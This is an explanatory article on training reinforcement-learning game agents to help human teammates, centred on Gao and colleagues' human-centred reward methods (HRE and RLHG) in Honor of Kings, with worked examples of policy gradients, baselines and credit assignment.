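# Training game agents to help human teammates play better

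## Why an agent that wins can be a poor teammate

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. These agents now match or beat expert humans at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. In those matches, the human was usually the opponent. When the human is a teammate, developers have mostly still trained agents to win, and an agent can win while leaving its teammate little to do.

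Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*. A human and an agent stand on either side of an obstacle, and their team has to get a coin. Only the agent can move the obstacle. It can push the obstacle towards the human, walk through and take the coin, or pull the obstacle back to its own side so that the human gets the coin. A conference poster by Gao and colleagues gives the task reward as +1 in both cases, and the value of the human's experience as 0 in the first and +1 in the second. An agent trained on the task reward alone might therefore settle on either, but with one realistic complication, it settles on taking the coin itself.

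### How the training works

Suppose that after a push the agent reaches the coin on the third step, and after a pull the human, who is slower, reaches it on the fifth. (These speeds are invented.) The *state* is where the two players, the obstacle and the coin are at a given moment. The *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An untrained agent might push half the time and pull half the time. In larger games a player sees only part of the state, so the policy has to use what the player can observe.

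The *reward* is the number that arrives after each step, here 0, 0, 1 after a push and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 after a pull. The *discounted return* adds up the rewards still to come and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the push has a return of 0.9² = 0.81 and the pull has a return of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. Long games need a discount factor closer to 1. Wukong, the Tencent agent that Gao and colleagues started from, uses 0.998, so a reward about 346 steps away still counts for half its value.

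The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state *s* under policy π. For the half-and-half agent, it is the average of 0.81 and 0.656, or 0.733. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus this value, so pushing has an advantage of +0.077 and pulling −0.077. In the coin example as drawn, taking the coin and letting the human have it are tied. If the human is slower, letting them have it becomes a mistake by the only measure available to the training process.

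Advantages become behaviour through the *policy gradient*. A network with adjustable parameters θ computes the policy, and training shifts θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat{A}_n\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$$

where *n* runs over the *N* moves in a batch of recorded play and Âₙ is the estimated advantage of each move. The shift makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. Take the simplest policy there is, a single parameter θ with a push probability of 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the expected gradient is 0.5 × 0.077 ≈ 0.038. A step of size 10 moves θ to 0.38 and the push probability from 50% to about 60%. Repeat this often enough and the agent always takes the coin itself.

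In a real game nobody knows the true values, so a second network estimates them, and its errors also supply the advantage. The error after one step is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state: δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). After the push there is no reward yet, but the coin is now two steps away and the new state is worth 0.9. So δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.733 = 0.077, which is the same advantage as before, calculated without finishing the game.

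Collecting games is expensive, and it is tempting to make many updates from one batch. With the plain policy gradient this often wrecks the policy. One remedy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. Wukong uses a variant of it. PPO tracks the ratio *r* between an action's probability under the new policy and under the policy that collected the data, and maximises the batch average of

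$$\min\left(r_n\hat{A}_n,\ \text{clip}(r_n,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_n\right)$$

with ε typically 0.2. If the push probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and the push contributes 1.2 × 0.077 ≈ 0.092. If it goes to 0.7, the ratio is 1.4, but the clip holds the contribution at 0.092, so there is nothing more to gain from that batch. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose: where a change of policy has made things worse, the full penalty stays. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint at all. Clipping is a weaker guarantee than it looks. As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, it limits the incentive to move the ratio and leaves the ratio itself free.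 Wukong adds a second clip for bad actions that have suddenly become much more probable. At a ratio of 10, pulling would contribute −0.77; the second clip stops it at three times the advantage, or −0.23.

None of these methods determines what the reward should count. Gao and colleagues call the usual choice the *self-centred objective*: the agent maximises only the expected task return, even when a human is on its team. An agent that adapts skilfully to its human partner still has a self-centred objective if it adapts only to serve the task. Their alternative, the *human-centred objective*, also counts how well the human achieves their own goals.

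### Self-play and unfamiliar partners

People can't fill the other seats in a team game during training because agents need too much experience. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) gave each learner in one population of agents more than 20 billion steps. The standard solution is *self-play*, in which copies of the agent take every seat. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that a self-play agent only ever needs to coordinate with itself. It treats its partner as part of the environment, so the action values it learns are correct for the partner it trained with.

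*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why self-play worked so well against human champions but can fail with human teammates. In the first tree, the players are opponents. The agent picks the branch where it can expect 3 points against best play, but the human blunders and the agent gets 7. Its wrong expectation about the human does not lower its score. In the second tree, the players share a score. The agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays well, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

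The pair can do badly even when the human makes no mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent, which trains with a copy of itself, settles on one of the nine because its copy does the same and the pair scores a perfect 1. If it then plays with a stranger who trained the same way and settled on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, but self-play never selects it because it is worth less when playing with a copy. Playing well with a partner never met in training is called *zero-shot coordination*, and a high self-play score is poor evidence of it. One remedy is to train the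 agent with a human model, a program that imitates people, as its partner.

### The three games

*Honor of Kings* is a commercial game in which two teams of five play on a symmetrical map with three turret-guarded lanes and jungle areas between them. Each player controls one of more than a hundred heroes. Heroes fight each other, gather gold and experience, and kill monsters for bonuses, and a team wins by destroying the crystal in the enemy base. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one human plays with four agents. Teammates can come into conflict over resources, as in the coin example. In one match that Gao and colleagues analyse, a participant and a Wukong agent both went for the same monster, and the agent got it.

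*Overcooked* puts two cooks in a small grid kitchen. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the cooks place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a dish and serve it. Both then receive 20 points, and neither has a separate score. In one cramped kitchen the cooks collide, and in another neither can finish a soup alone. In a typical failure, the human is near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best plan is for the human to fetch the onion and the agent to serve, but the human reasonably reaches for a dish. An agent that expects an optimal partner assumes the human will fetch the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser and the pot stays unfilled.

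*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to stack each colour in order. On a turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared tokens on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. Three failed plays end the game with a score of 0; otherwise, the team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

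There are too few hints to describe every card, so good players read meaning into the choice of hint. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) introduces a test that can detect this extra meaning but cannot measure how much there is. The test compares how often played cards failed with how often they should have failed, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicts. For pairs of simple rule-based programs, the difference was −0.6 points. The human games came from a website whose community publishes its own conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller effect.

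Self-play agents also develop conventions, but these are private to each agent. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to show that its partner's fourth card could be discarded, and another, trained in the same way, that used them to show which card to play. The best of these agents scored 20 or more when paired with themselves, but some scored close to zero when paired with each other. Hu and colleagues report an even larger drop for a stronger method, from 23.97 points to 2.52.

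With people the result is less extreme but still bad. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with a leading self-play agent and one with an agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions. They averaged 9.15 points with the first and 15.75 with the second. Letting teams keep their points after a third failed play raised these averages, and 85% of the games with the self-play agent ended that way. Five years later, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with models of human players based on more than 100,000 recorded two-player games, and scored lost games as 0. The human models averaged 22.76 points with each other and 10.16 with a self-play PPO agent.

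### Four things that "helping" can mean

So far, a poor teammate has meant one that lowers the team's score. The agent in the coin example doesn't lower the score. It gets the coin every time, so calling it a poor teammate requires a different definition of help. Researchers use at least four definitions, and they often measure one kind of help in an experiment and draw conclusions about another.

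The self-centred objective rewards a higher team score, but that score can rise or stay high while the human contributes very little. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the trained agent could do most of the cooking alone. The team's score held steady between rounds even as the numbers of dishes delivered by the human and by the agent changed. The total score alone would not have shown this change or whatever the people were learning.

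A second meaning is a higher score for the human during the game. Someone has to define that score, and in *Honor of Kings* it is not simply victory. When Gao and colleagues asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match, a high MVP score, the game's rating of individual performance, got more votes than winning. Points for progress on such goals are *human rewards*, and their discounted sum over the rest of the game is the *human return*. The human return can rise while the team score falls. Participants whose agents had trained to raise the human return did better on all four personal goals measured but won somewhat fewer matches.

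A good teammate also gives people a good experience, meaning that they enjoy the game, trust the agent and want to play with it again. Gao and colleagues define experience as the achievement of the human's goals, so by definition it matches the human's score. This is convenient because a training process can count kills but not enjoyment. Whether score and enjoyment go together is an empirical question, though, so they were right to ask their participants as well. The team's score is also an unreliable measure of experience. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with a range of agents and found that the final score only weakly predicted which agents people liked. In the Overcooked experiments of Strouse and colleagues, however, the agent that scored best with people was also the one they preferred.

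Last, an agent might leave the human a better player after it leaves. But a human who collects the coin after the agent has pulled the obstacle away still cannot move an obstacle. The closest evidence, from puzzles with AI assistants rather than game teammates, suggests that help can improve performance now without improving later skill. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. People chose whether to ask, so some of that gap may have existed from the start. But those who asked were also faster with the AI than they later were without it.

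In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had participants solve an endgame puzzle in Connect Four or Othello with a chat assistant that had been given the best next move, and then solve similar puzzles alone. People whose assistant explained the position tended to do better afterwards (a rank correlation of +0.23), and people whose assistant supplied the next move tended to do worse (−0.24). These correlations are modest and do not establish that the style of help caused the difference. Still, supplying the best move is the surest way to raise the score in the current puzzle, and an agent would learn to do it if its reward stopped at the end of the game.

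## Adding the human's goals to the agent's reward

The simplest way to train a more helpful agent is to reward it for the human's successes as well as the team's. Gao and colleagues used their survey of players, who rated a high MVP score above winning, to choose which successes to count.

### From a vote to a reward

The 30 voters would later play with the agents. Half were from the top 1% of *Honor of Kings* players and half from the top 30%. Each person could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, and could add others. The top five were MVP score, victory, participation in team fights, highlights (such as killing several enemies in quick succession) and resources. More kills, fewer deaths and more visible information got fewer votes.

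A vote like this shows how many players want something, but not how much they want it. If someone votes for both victory and a high MVP score, we still don't know how many defeats they would accept for a better score, and training requires a number for that trade-off.

The task reward already covered victory, so Gao and colleagues turned the other four goals into the human reward:

| Goal | What counts | Weight |
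|---|---|---|
| High MVP score | Killing an enemy hero | +1 |
| | Dying | −1 |
| | Assisting a kill | +1 |
| | Damaging an enemy hero | +0.3 |
| | Remaining health | +3 |
| High participation | Percentage of players in the team fight | +1 |
| More highlights | Double, triple, quadruple or quintuple kill | +2 |
| More resources | Red or blue buff (a temporary bonus) | +1 |
| | Health cake (restores health) | +1 |

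If the human makes a double kill, the two kills earn 1 point each and the highlight earns 2, for a total of 4. Destroying the enemy base and winning the match also earns 4 in Wukong's task reward. The comparison is rough because the task reward also gives points for many smaller things, including gold and attacks on turrets, but the human reward is clearly not a small bonus. The five items under MVP score also appear in the task reward with the same weights.

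### One objective with two parts

The method adds the two expected returns together:

$$J(\theta) = V^{\pi_\theta,\pi_H}(s) + \alpha\,V_H^{\pi_\theta,\pi_H}(s)$$

Here *V* is the expected task return and *V_H* is the expected human return when agents with policy π_θ play alongside a human with policy π_H. The human's policy stays fixed during training. The weight α sets how much human return counts relative to task return. At α = 0 the agent's objective is self-centred, and at α = 2 one point of human return counts as much as two points of task return.

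The policy gradient changes in the same way:

$$\nabla J(\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\,\big(A(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,A_H(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

*A* is the ordinary advantage, calculated from the task return, and *o* is what the agent observes. In this version, the *human-centred advantage*, *A_H*, is how much better the human can expect to do after the agent's action than on average under the agent's current policy. A second value network estimates that average.

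In the coin example, suppose the human reward is +1 when the human gets the coin. Pushing the obstacle still has a task return of 0.81 and a human return of 0. Pulling it has a task return of 0.656 and a human return of 0.656. Pulling therefore has the higher combined return when 0.656 × (1 + α) exceeds 0.81, or when α is above about 0.235. At α = 2, the combined returns are 1.97 for pulling and 0.81 for pushing. If the agent does each half the time, the advantage of pushing falls from +0.077 to 0.077 − 2 × 0.328 = −0.579. Training now makes pushing rarer.

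Raising α helps the human only up to a point. Gao and colleagues tried several values and chose 2. They tested their main agent, which trains on human gain (the human's improvement over a baseline), with a human model as its teammate. As α rose, the human model did better on its personal goals, but the team won fewer matches. When α was too large, the win rate fell so far that the MVP score fell too.

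### Credit for what the human did alone

The human in the coin example can't reach the coin without help, so all of the human return comes from the agent's help. In a real match, a good player gets kills and resources without any help, and the agent receives the human reward for those too. Gao and colleagues call this the human-agent credit assignment problem. Training can therefore reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing when the human succeeded.

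To see how much this matters, the researchers trained an agent, Human Reward Enhancement (HRE), on the combined objective. HRE started as a copy of Wukong, then spent half its training in teams with a human model and half in teams of only agents. In a test of 10,000 games, four HRE agents and the human model played against four Wukong agents and the same human model. If HRE were no different from Wukong, the two teams would be identical and each should win about half the games.

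The human model did better on all four personal goals with HRE than with Wukong. But the HRE agent followed the human model around for the entire game, apparently to raise the model's participation and highlights, and the team's win rate dropped sharply, to a level Gao and colleagues called "extremely low". They left HRE out of their trial with real players, so it is not known whether people would have enjoyed playing with it.

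Credit assignment is only a partial explanation, because the human-centred advantage already subtracts the human return expected under the current policy. If nothing the agent does affects the human's return, the true advantage of every action is zero, however well the human plays. But training estimates the advantage from noisy samples. Suppose the human has an even chance of earning a point whatever the agent does. The estimated advantage is then +0.5 in one game and −0.5 in another, and an α of 2 doubles both. These errors eventually cancel out, but it would take about 170 games for the typical error in the average to shrink to 0.077, the size of the agent's own incentive to push the obstacle.

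HRE may also have followed the human because doing so raised its reward. Gao and colleagues describe the participation item as the percentage of players taking part in the team fight, which an agent can presumably raise by showing up. Their human-gain agent had the same human reward and the same α, and its win rate dropped only slightly, so the weights can't be the whole explanation. But they chose α = 2 by testing the human-gain agent, not HRE, so HRE might have lost fewer matches with a smaller α.

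One way to assign credit to an agent is to compare the team's result with the result it would have had without that agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for collaborating agents by removing one agent and keeping the others fixed. An agent gets no credit if removing it doesn't change the result. In *Honor of Kings*, removing an agent would leave four players against five, so even a poor teammate might look useful. Human gain avoids this problem by comparing the agent with its original version.

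### Other ways to count a partner's welfare

Similar objectives existed before HRE. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, wanted to stop agents from causing harm that their designers had forgotten to penalise. Their agent acts first and other people or programs use the same space afterwards. Its reward is

$$r(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s')$$

where *r₁* is the agent's own reward and the second term arrives only when the agent finishes. *F* estimates how well the others can do from the state it leaves behind. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients".

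In one test, the agent cooks with peanuts and the next cook has an allergy. With only its own reward, the agent leaves the kitchen contaminated, and the next cook can't cook. An agent that considers only its own future options takes one extra step to clean, but that doesn't help someone with an allergy. The considerate agent takes two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the next cook loses no time. In another test, the considerate agent takes one step to turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps.

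*F* can be the average over everything the others might want or the worst case. It can also be the lower of the others' prospects at the end and at the start, so that the agent loses reward for making things worse but gains nothing for making them better. This rule is sensible for avoiding damage but poorly suited to a teammate. In the coin example, it doesn't penalize the agent for taking the coin, because the human could not have reached it alone and is no worse off.

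A version for two agents acting at the same time, in the preprint *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), is closer to the combined objective. Both agents need the only key to a factory to make a box. The second agent follows fixed rules and the first learns with α₁ = 1:

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
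| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight α₂ passes 1/90. It loses 8 points by letting the second agent go first and spares the second a loss of 8, so this is worthwhile only when α₂ is above 1. A tiny weight is therefore enough to get almost all the benefit. In the sequential version, Alamdari and colleagues found that a large weight made the first agent carry extra materials for the second. The first agent lost more by doing this than the second gained, which lowered their average reward.

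When an agent affects more than one person, helping one can hurt another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that shares a route with Alice, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her garden, and Bob, who wants to get to the exit. When the agent gives Alice's reward a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. When the weight is 10, keeping Bob out as well is worth 200 points to the agent, so it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and Bob has to take the long way round. The paper suggests alternatives, such as giving more weight to whoever is worst off. Gao and colleagues studied only teams with one human and left teams with several to future work.

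All the experiments on considerate agents used small grid worlds, simulated partners, and estimates of the partners' welfare that the researchers supplied. If those estimates are wrong, an agent meant to help may do harm. The weights also depend on the units of each reward, so an α of 2 in *Honor of Kings* and an α₂ of 2 in the factory do not represent the same amount of consideration.

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) uses a target split instead of a weight, expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent pursues only its own reward, and at 45° it aims for an equal share with its partner. In their game, Coins, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents trained at 0° took everything and their combined score stayed around zero, while agents trained at 45° learned to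 leave each other's coins alone and their combined score rose. A target also limits sacrifice, because an agent that gives everything away misses the equal split.

More recent work tries to estimate the weight from data. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers it from recorded behaviour, on a scale where 0 means ignoring others and 1 means valuing their welfare as much as one's own. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) notes that researchers usually choose such weights by hand, and instead estimates a guilt weight of 1.118 from changes in the reported happiness of 40 people playing a lottery game. Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option for a pair of players 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. This makes an agent about as considerate as people are in that game, but a player might want a more or less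 considerate teammate.

### When points stand in for what players value

Even the best choice of α can't correct a human reward that measures the wrong things. Players in Gao and colleagues' study voted for a high MVP score, which the researchers turned into a reward based on kills, deaths, assists, damage and health. "More kills" was a separate option that missed the top five, but the human reward counts kills under MVP score and counts them again when they make a highlight. The weights are also the same for everyone, including a player who would rather defend a lane than join every fight.

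An agent can raise these numbers in ways that players may not value. It could weaken an enemy and leave the final blow to the human, who would earn the same point as for a kill they fought for. Some players would be delighted and others would feel patronised, but the human reward is the same in both cases.

McKee and colleagues found a similar gap when people played Coins for money. Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from the generous agents, even though it earned them more. In one experiment, 301 people played a round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their ratings of the agent's warmth and competence explained more than twice as much of the variation in that choice as their scores did (0.242 against 0.101, where 1 would mean explaining all of it). Score still mattered, but an agent trained only to raise people's scores would miss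 much of what made them want to play with it again.

Gao and colleagues suggest that where players' experience is hard to quantify, a program could learn the human reward from their feedback. McKee and colleagues also propose training on people's preferences, but warn that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Learning from feedback would remove the need to guess the weights for kills and health cakes. But the agent would still search for whatever scores well, and the learned reward could be wrong for behaviour that no player had seen or rated.

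## Measuring the agent's help against a human baseline

HRE rewards the agent for everything the human achieves. Gao and colleagues' main method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), published in January 2024, subtracts the *human baseline*, which is the return the same human would be expected to achieve when playing with the original agent.

RLHG did better than HRE with the human model. But subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction in which training moves a policy, so something else in the method probably explains the better result.

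### The two stages

Stage one estimates the baseline. Gao and colleagues freeze the original Wukong policy, π₀, and record matches in which Wukong agents play alongside the human model, π_H. A new network, V_φ, learns to predict the human return from each state:

$$V_\phi(s) \approx V_H^{\pi_0,\pi_H}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0,\pi_H}\left[G^H_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The baseline should be high for a healthy human with two weakened enemies nearby and low for a human who is about to die. The network learns the same way as the value network in the coin example. It separately predicts MVP score, participation, highlights and resources. This stage took 12 hours on a cluster with 49,600 processor cores and 288 graphics cards.

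The human model had four Wukong teammates in these matches, so the baseline includes every kill that those teammates made possible. It therefore isn't quite "the human's own contribution" to the human return, as Gao and colleagues describe it on their conference poster.

Stage two trains the agent, and V_φ no longer changes. The agent starts as a copy of Wukong and its policy, π_θ, changes as it plays. The *human gain* of an action is the expected human return after that action, minus the baseline:

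$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\pi_H}\left[G^H_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a\right] - V_H^{\pi_0,\pi_H}(s)$$

Nobody knows the true expectation, so the algorithm takes the human return from the recorded game and subtracts V_φ.

Another network, Δ_ω, learns how large a gain to expect from an action that helps. It trains only on moves with a positive gain:

$$L(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{I}(\Delta(s,a))\,\lVert \Delta(s,a) - \Delta_\omega(s)\rVert_2\right]$$

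The indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the gain is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the double bars measure how far the prediction was from the gain. The network takes the absolute value of its output, so it can never predict a negative gain. The human-centred advantage is the gain minus this prediction:

$$\hat{A}_H(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \Delta_\omega(s)$$

PPO then updates the policy with A + αÂ_H, where A is the ordinary task advantage, Â_H is the human-centred advantage, and α is 2. An action's human-centred advantage is positive only if it helps the human more than the average helpful action does.

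As with HRE, half the training games have teams of only agents, and the human term is not used in them. Gao and colleagues found that training only in games with the human model made the agent worse at winning. An extra input to the policy, called the *task gate*, is 1 in games with the human model and 0 in the others. Stage two took another 40 hours.

### A worked example

Suppose the human is about to fight a monster, and a nearby agent is equally likely to do one of three things. The human baseline is 4. (All the numbers are invented.)

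| | Takes the monster | Goes elsewhere | Guards the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human return | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Human gain | −1 | +1 | +5 |
| RLHG advantage | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| Ordinary advantage | −2.67 | −0.67 | +3.33 |

The two positive gains average 3. Subtracting 3 from each gain gives the RLHG advantages. The ordinary advantages, which HRE would use, are the human returns minus their average of 5.67.

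Now suppose taking the monster helps the team, and the task advantages are +2, 0 and −2. With an α of 2, the combined RLHG advantages are −6, −4 and +2. An agent trained only to win would learn to take the monster, whereas the RLHG agent learns to guard the human.

### Results with the human model

Gao and colleagues tested RLHG in the same 10,000-game comparison as HRE and repeated the training with five random seeds. The human model did better with RLHG than with Wukong on all four personal goals, and RLHG had the best result of the three agents on most of them. The team won slightly fewer games with RLHG than with Wukong. RLHG followed the human model more than Wukong did, though less than HRE, and Gao and colleagues observed that most of this following was useful.

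The human model in the test was also the agent's training partner, so the result shows that RLHG learned to help this particular partner, though the team won less often. The later trial with people is a better test of whether the agent can help other partners. Gao and colleagues also used this human model to choose α, so that choice has the same limitation.

The researchers also tested a way to vary the agent's help during a match. Wukong's original value network estimates how well the team is doing, and the program rescales this estimate and compares it with a threshold ξ. When the estimate is above ξ, the program sets the task gate to 1 and the agent helps. When it is below ξ, the program sets the gate to 0 and the agent doesn't help. The agent therefore always helps at ξ = 0 and never helps at ξ = 1. Raising the threshold increased the win rate but reduced the human model's performance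 on its own goals.

A developer can change the threshold ξ without retraining the agent. But with this threshold, the agent helps the human least when the team is losing. Some players would want that, since the match is still at stake. Others would care most about getting a kill or two in a match they expected to lose. Gao and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to suit the player, but they tested it only with the human model.

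They also plotted the gain network's predictions during two matches with people. In one, the agent accompanied the participant to a fight, and in the other it left a monster for the participant. The predicted gain was positive in both and peaked when the participant achieved the goal. The positive values are weak evidence that the agent was helping, because the network cannot output negative values. The timing of the peaks is more informative, since it suggests the network had learned which moments matter to the player.

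### Why the baseline cancels out

The two sets of advantages in the worked example differ by the same amount, 1.33, for every action. Writing out the RLHG advantage shows why:

$$\hat{A}_H(s,a) = G^H - \left(V_\phi(s) + \Delta_\omega(s)\right)$$

RLHG compares each human return with 4 + 3 = 7, and HRE compares it with 5.67. Neither number depends on which of the three actions the agent took.

Subtracting such a number has no effect on the expected policy gradient. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard proof in one line. For any function *b* of the state,

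$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't all rise at once. The subtracted amount can even be random, as long as it is independent of the sampled output given the input (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026).

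The worked example confirms this. Suppose each action has one adjustable parameter, and the action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that parameter. The expected push on the parameter is then the action's probability times the difference between its advantage and the average advantage. For guarding the human, the ordinary advantages give ⅓ × (3.33 − 0) = 1.11. The RLHG advantages average −1.33, so they give ⅓ × (2 + 1.33), also 1.11. The pushes on the other two actions' parameters are −0.89 and −0.22 under both methods.

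So if HRE and RLHG had the same policy and perfect estimates, they would update it in the same direction. The ordinary advantage in HRE already separates the agent's contribution from the human's, which is the benefit Gao and colleagues claim for RLHG.

The human baseline does still have one job. If Δ_ω learned the average of all the gains, positive and negative, it would predict 1.67 in the example. Added to the baseline of 4, that makes 5.67, the ordinary reference level, and V_φ would cancel out completely. Because Δ_ω learns only from positive gains, V_φ determines which outcomes go into the average:

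| Human baseline | Returns that beat it | Reference level | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 5, 9 | 5.67 | −2.67, −0.67, +3.33 |
| 4 | 5, 9 | 7 | −4, −2, +2 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | −6, −4, 0 |

A higher human baseline therefore makes the agent's advantages more negative, without changing the differences between them.

Luck has the same effect, because the algorithm uses the outcome of a single game. In the earlier example, the human has an even chance of earning a point whatever the agent does, so the baseline is 0.5 and the gain is either +0.5 or −0.5. The gain network is trained only on the lucky outcomes and learns to predict +0.5, so the advantages are 0 and −1. On average, the agent gets −0.5 for having no effect. The expected gradient is still correct, but the shift will be largest where the human's results vary most.

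### What could explain the better results

HRE and RLHG behaved very differently, so something must break the equivalence in practice. The experiments don't isolate the cause. For instance, they didn't include a version of RLHG with its gain network trained on all gains, which would have changed only the reference level, to the ordinary one.

Less noise is the usual reason for subtracting a baseline. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of moves, and a good baseline brings those estimates closer to their average. In the worked example, the variance of an update based on a single move depends on the reference level as follows:

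| Reference level | Variance of the update |
|---|---|
| 0 (no baseline) | 23.5 |
| 4 (human baseline alone) | 3.9 |
| 7 (RLHG) | 3.3 |
| 5.67 (ordinary average) | 2.1 |

RLHG is much better than using no baseline, but here it is noisier than the ordinary advantage. A well-trained HRE agent should therefore have had less noisy updates than the RLHG agent.

HRE may not have had a well-trained value network at the start, though. Its network for predicting the human return learns while the policy is changing, and Gao and colleagues mention no earlier training for it. In RLHG, V_φ has already had 12 hours to learn what the human achieves with Wukong when stage two begins, and the agent is still identical to Wukong at that point. If HRE's first predictions were near zero, the human-centred advantages in the example would be close to +3, +5 and +9. Training would then reinforce whatever the agent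 did, including taking the monster, and the updates would be about eleven times as noisy as with an accurate network. This resembles the failure Gao and colleagues describe, in which agents get credit without helping.

The problem would fade as the network learned, but by then the agent might have picked up bad habits. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed how this can happen. Their task had three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy strongly favoured the worst one. They compared two equally noisy baselines, one 0.5 above the level with the least noise and the other 0.5 below it. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs learned the best action. With the lower one, some runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7.

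A low baseline makes most outcomes look good, so the agent repeats whatever it has just done and has fewer chances to discover something better. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. In a simpler task with two actions worth 1 and 0, they set the baseline at −1 and ran training 100 times at each of three step sizes. Between 5% and 22% of the runs got stuck on the action worth 0, and larger steps made this more likely.

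They found a similar pattern in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, where nearby goals were worth 0.3 and 0.6 and the most distant was worth 1. When the baseline was 1 point below the value that minimizes noise, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the agent explored for longer and generally earned more, although it never fully settled on the best route. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also studies this effect, measuring how quickly other actions lose probability if a policy keeps sampling the same one. It suggests that slowing this loss may matter more than reducing noise.

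When the estimates are accurate, RLHG's reference level is never below the ordinary average, so it should discourage early commitment. Suppose that going elsewhere gave the human 7 instead of 5. The ordinary average would be 6.33, so sampling that action would reinforce it with an advantage of +0.67. RLHG would instead subtract 8, the average of the two returns above the baseline, giving an advantage of −1. Only guarding the human would then have a positive advantage. Chung and colleagues proved that a baseline between the best and second-best rewards leads to the best action in their three-action task, even when another baseline is less noisy.

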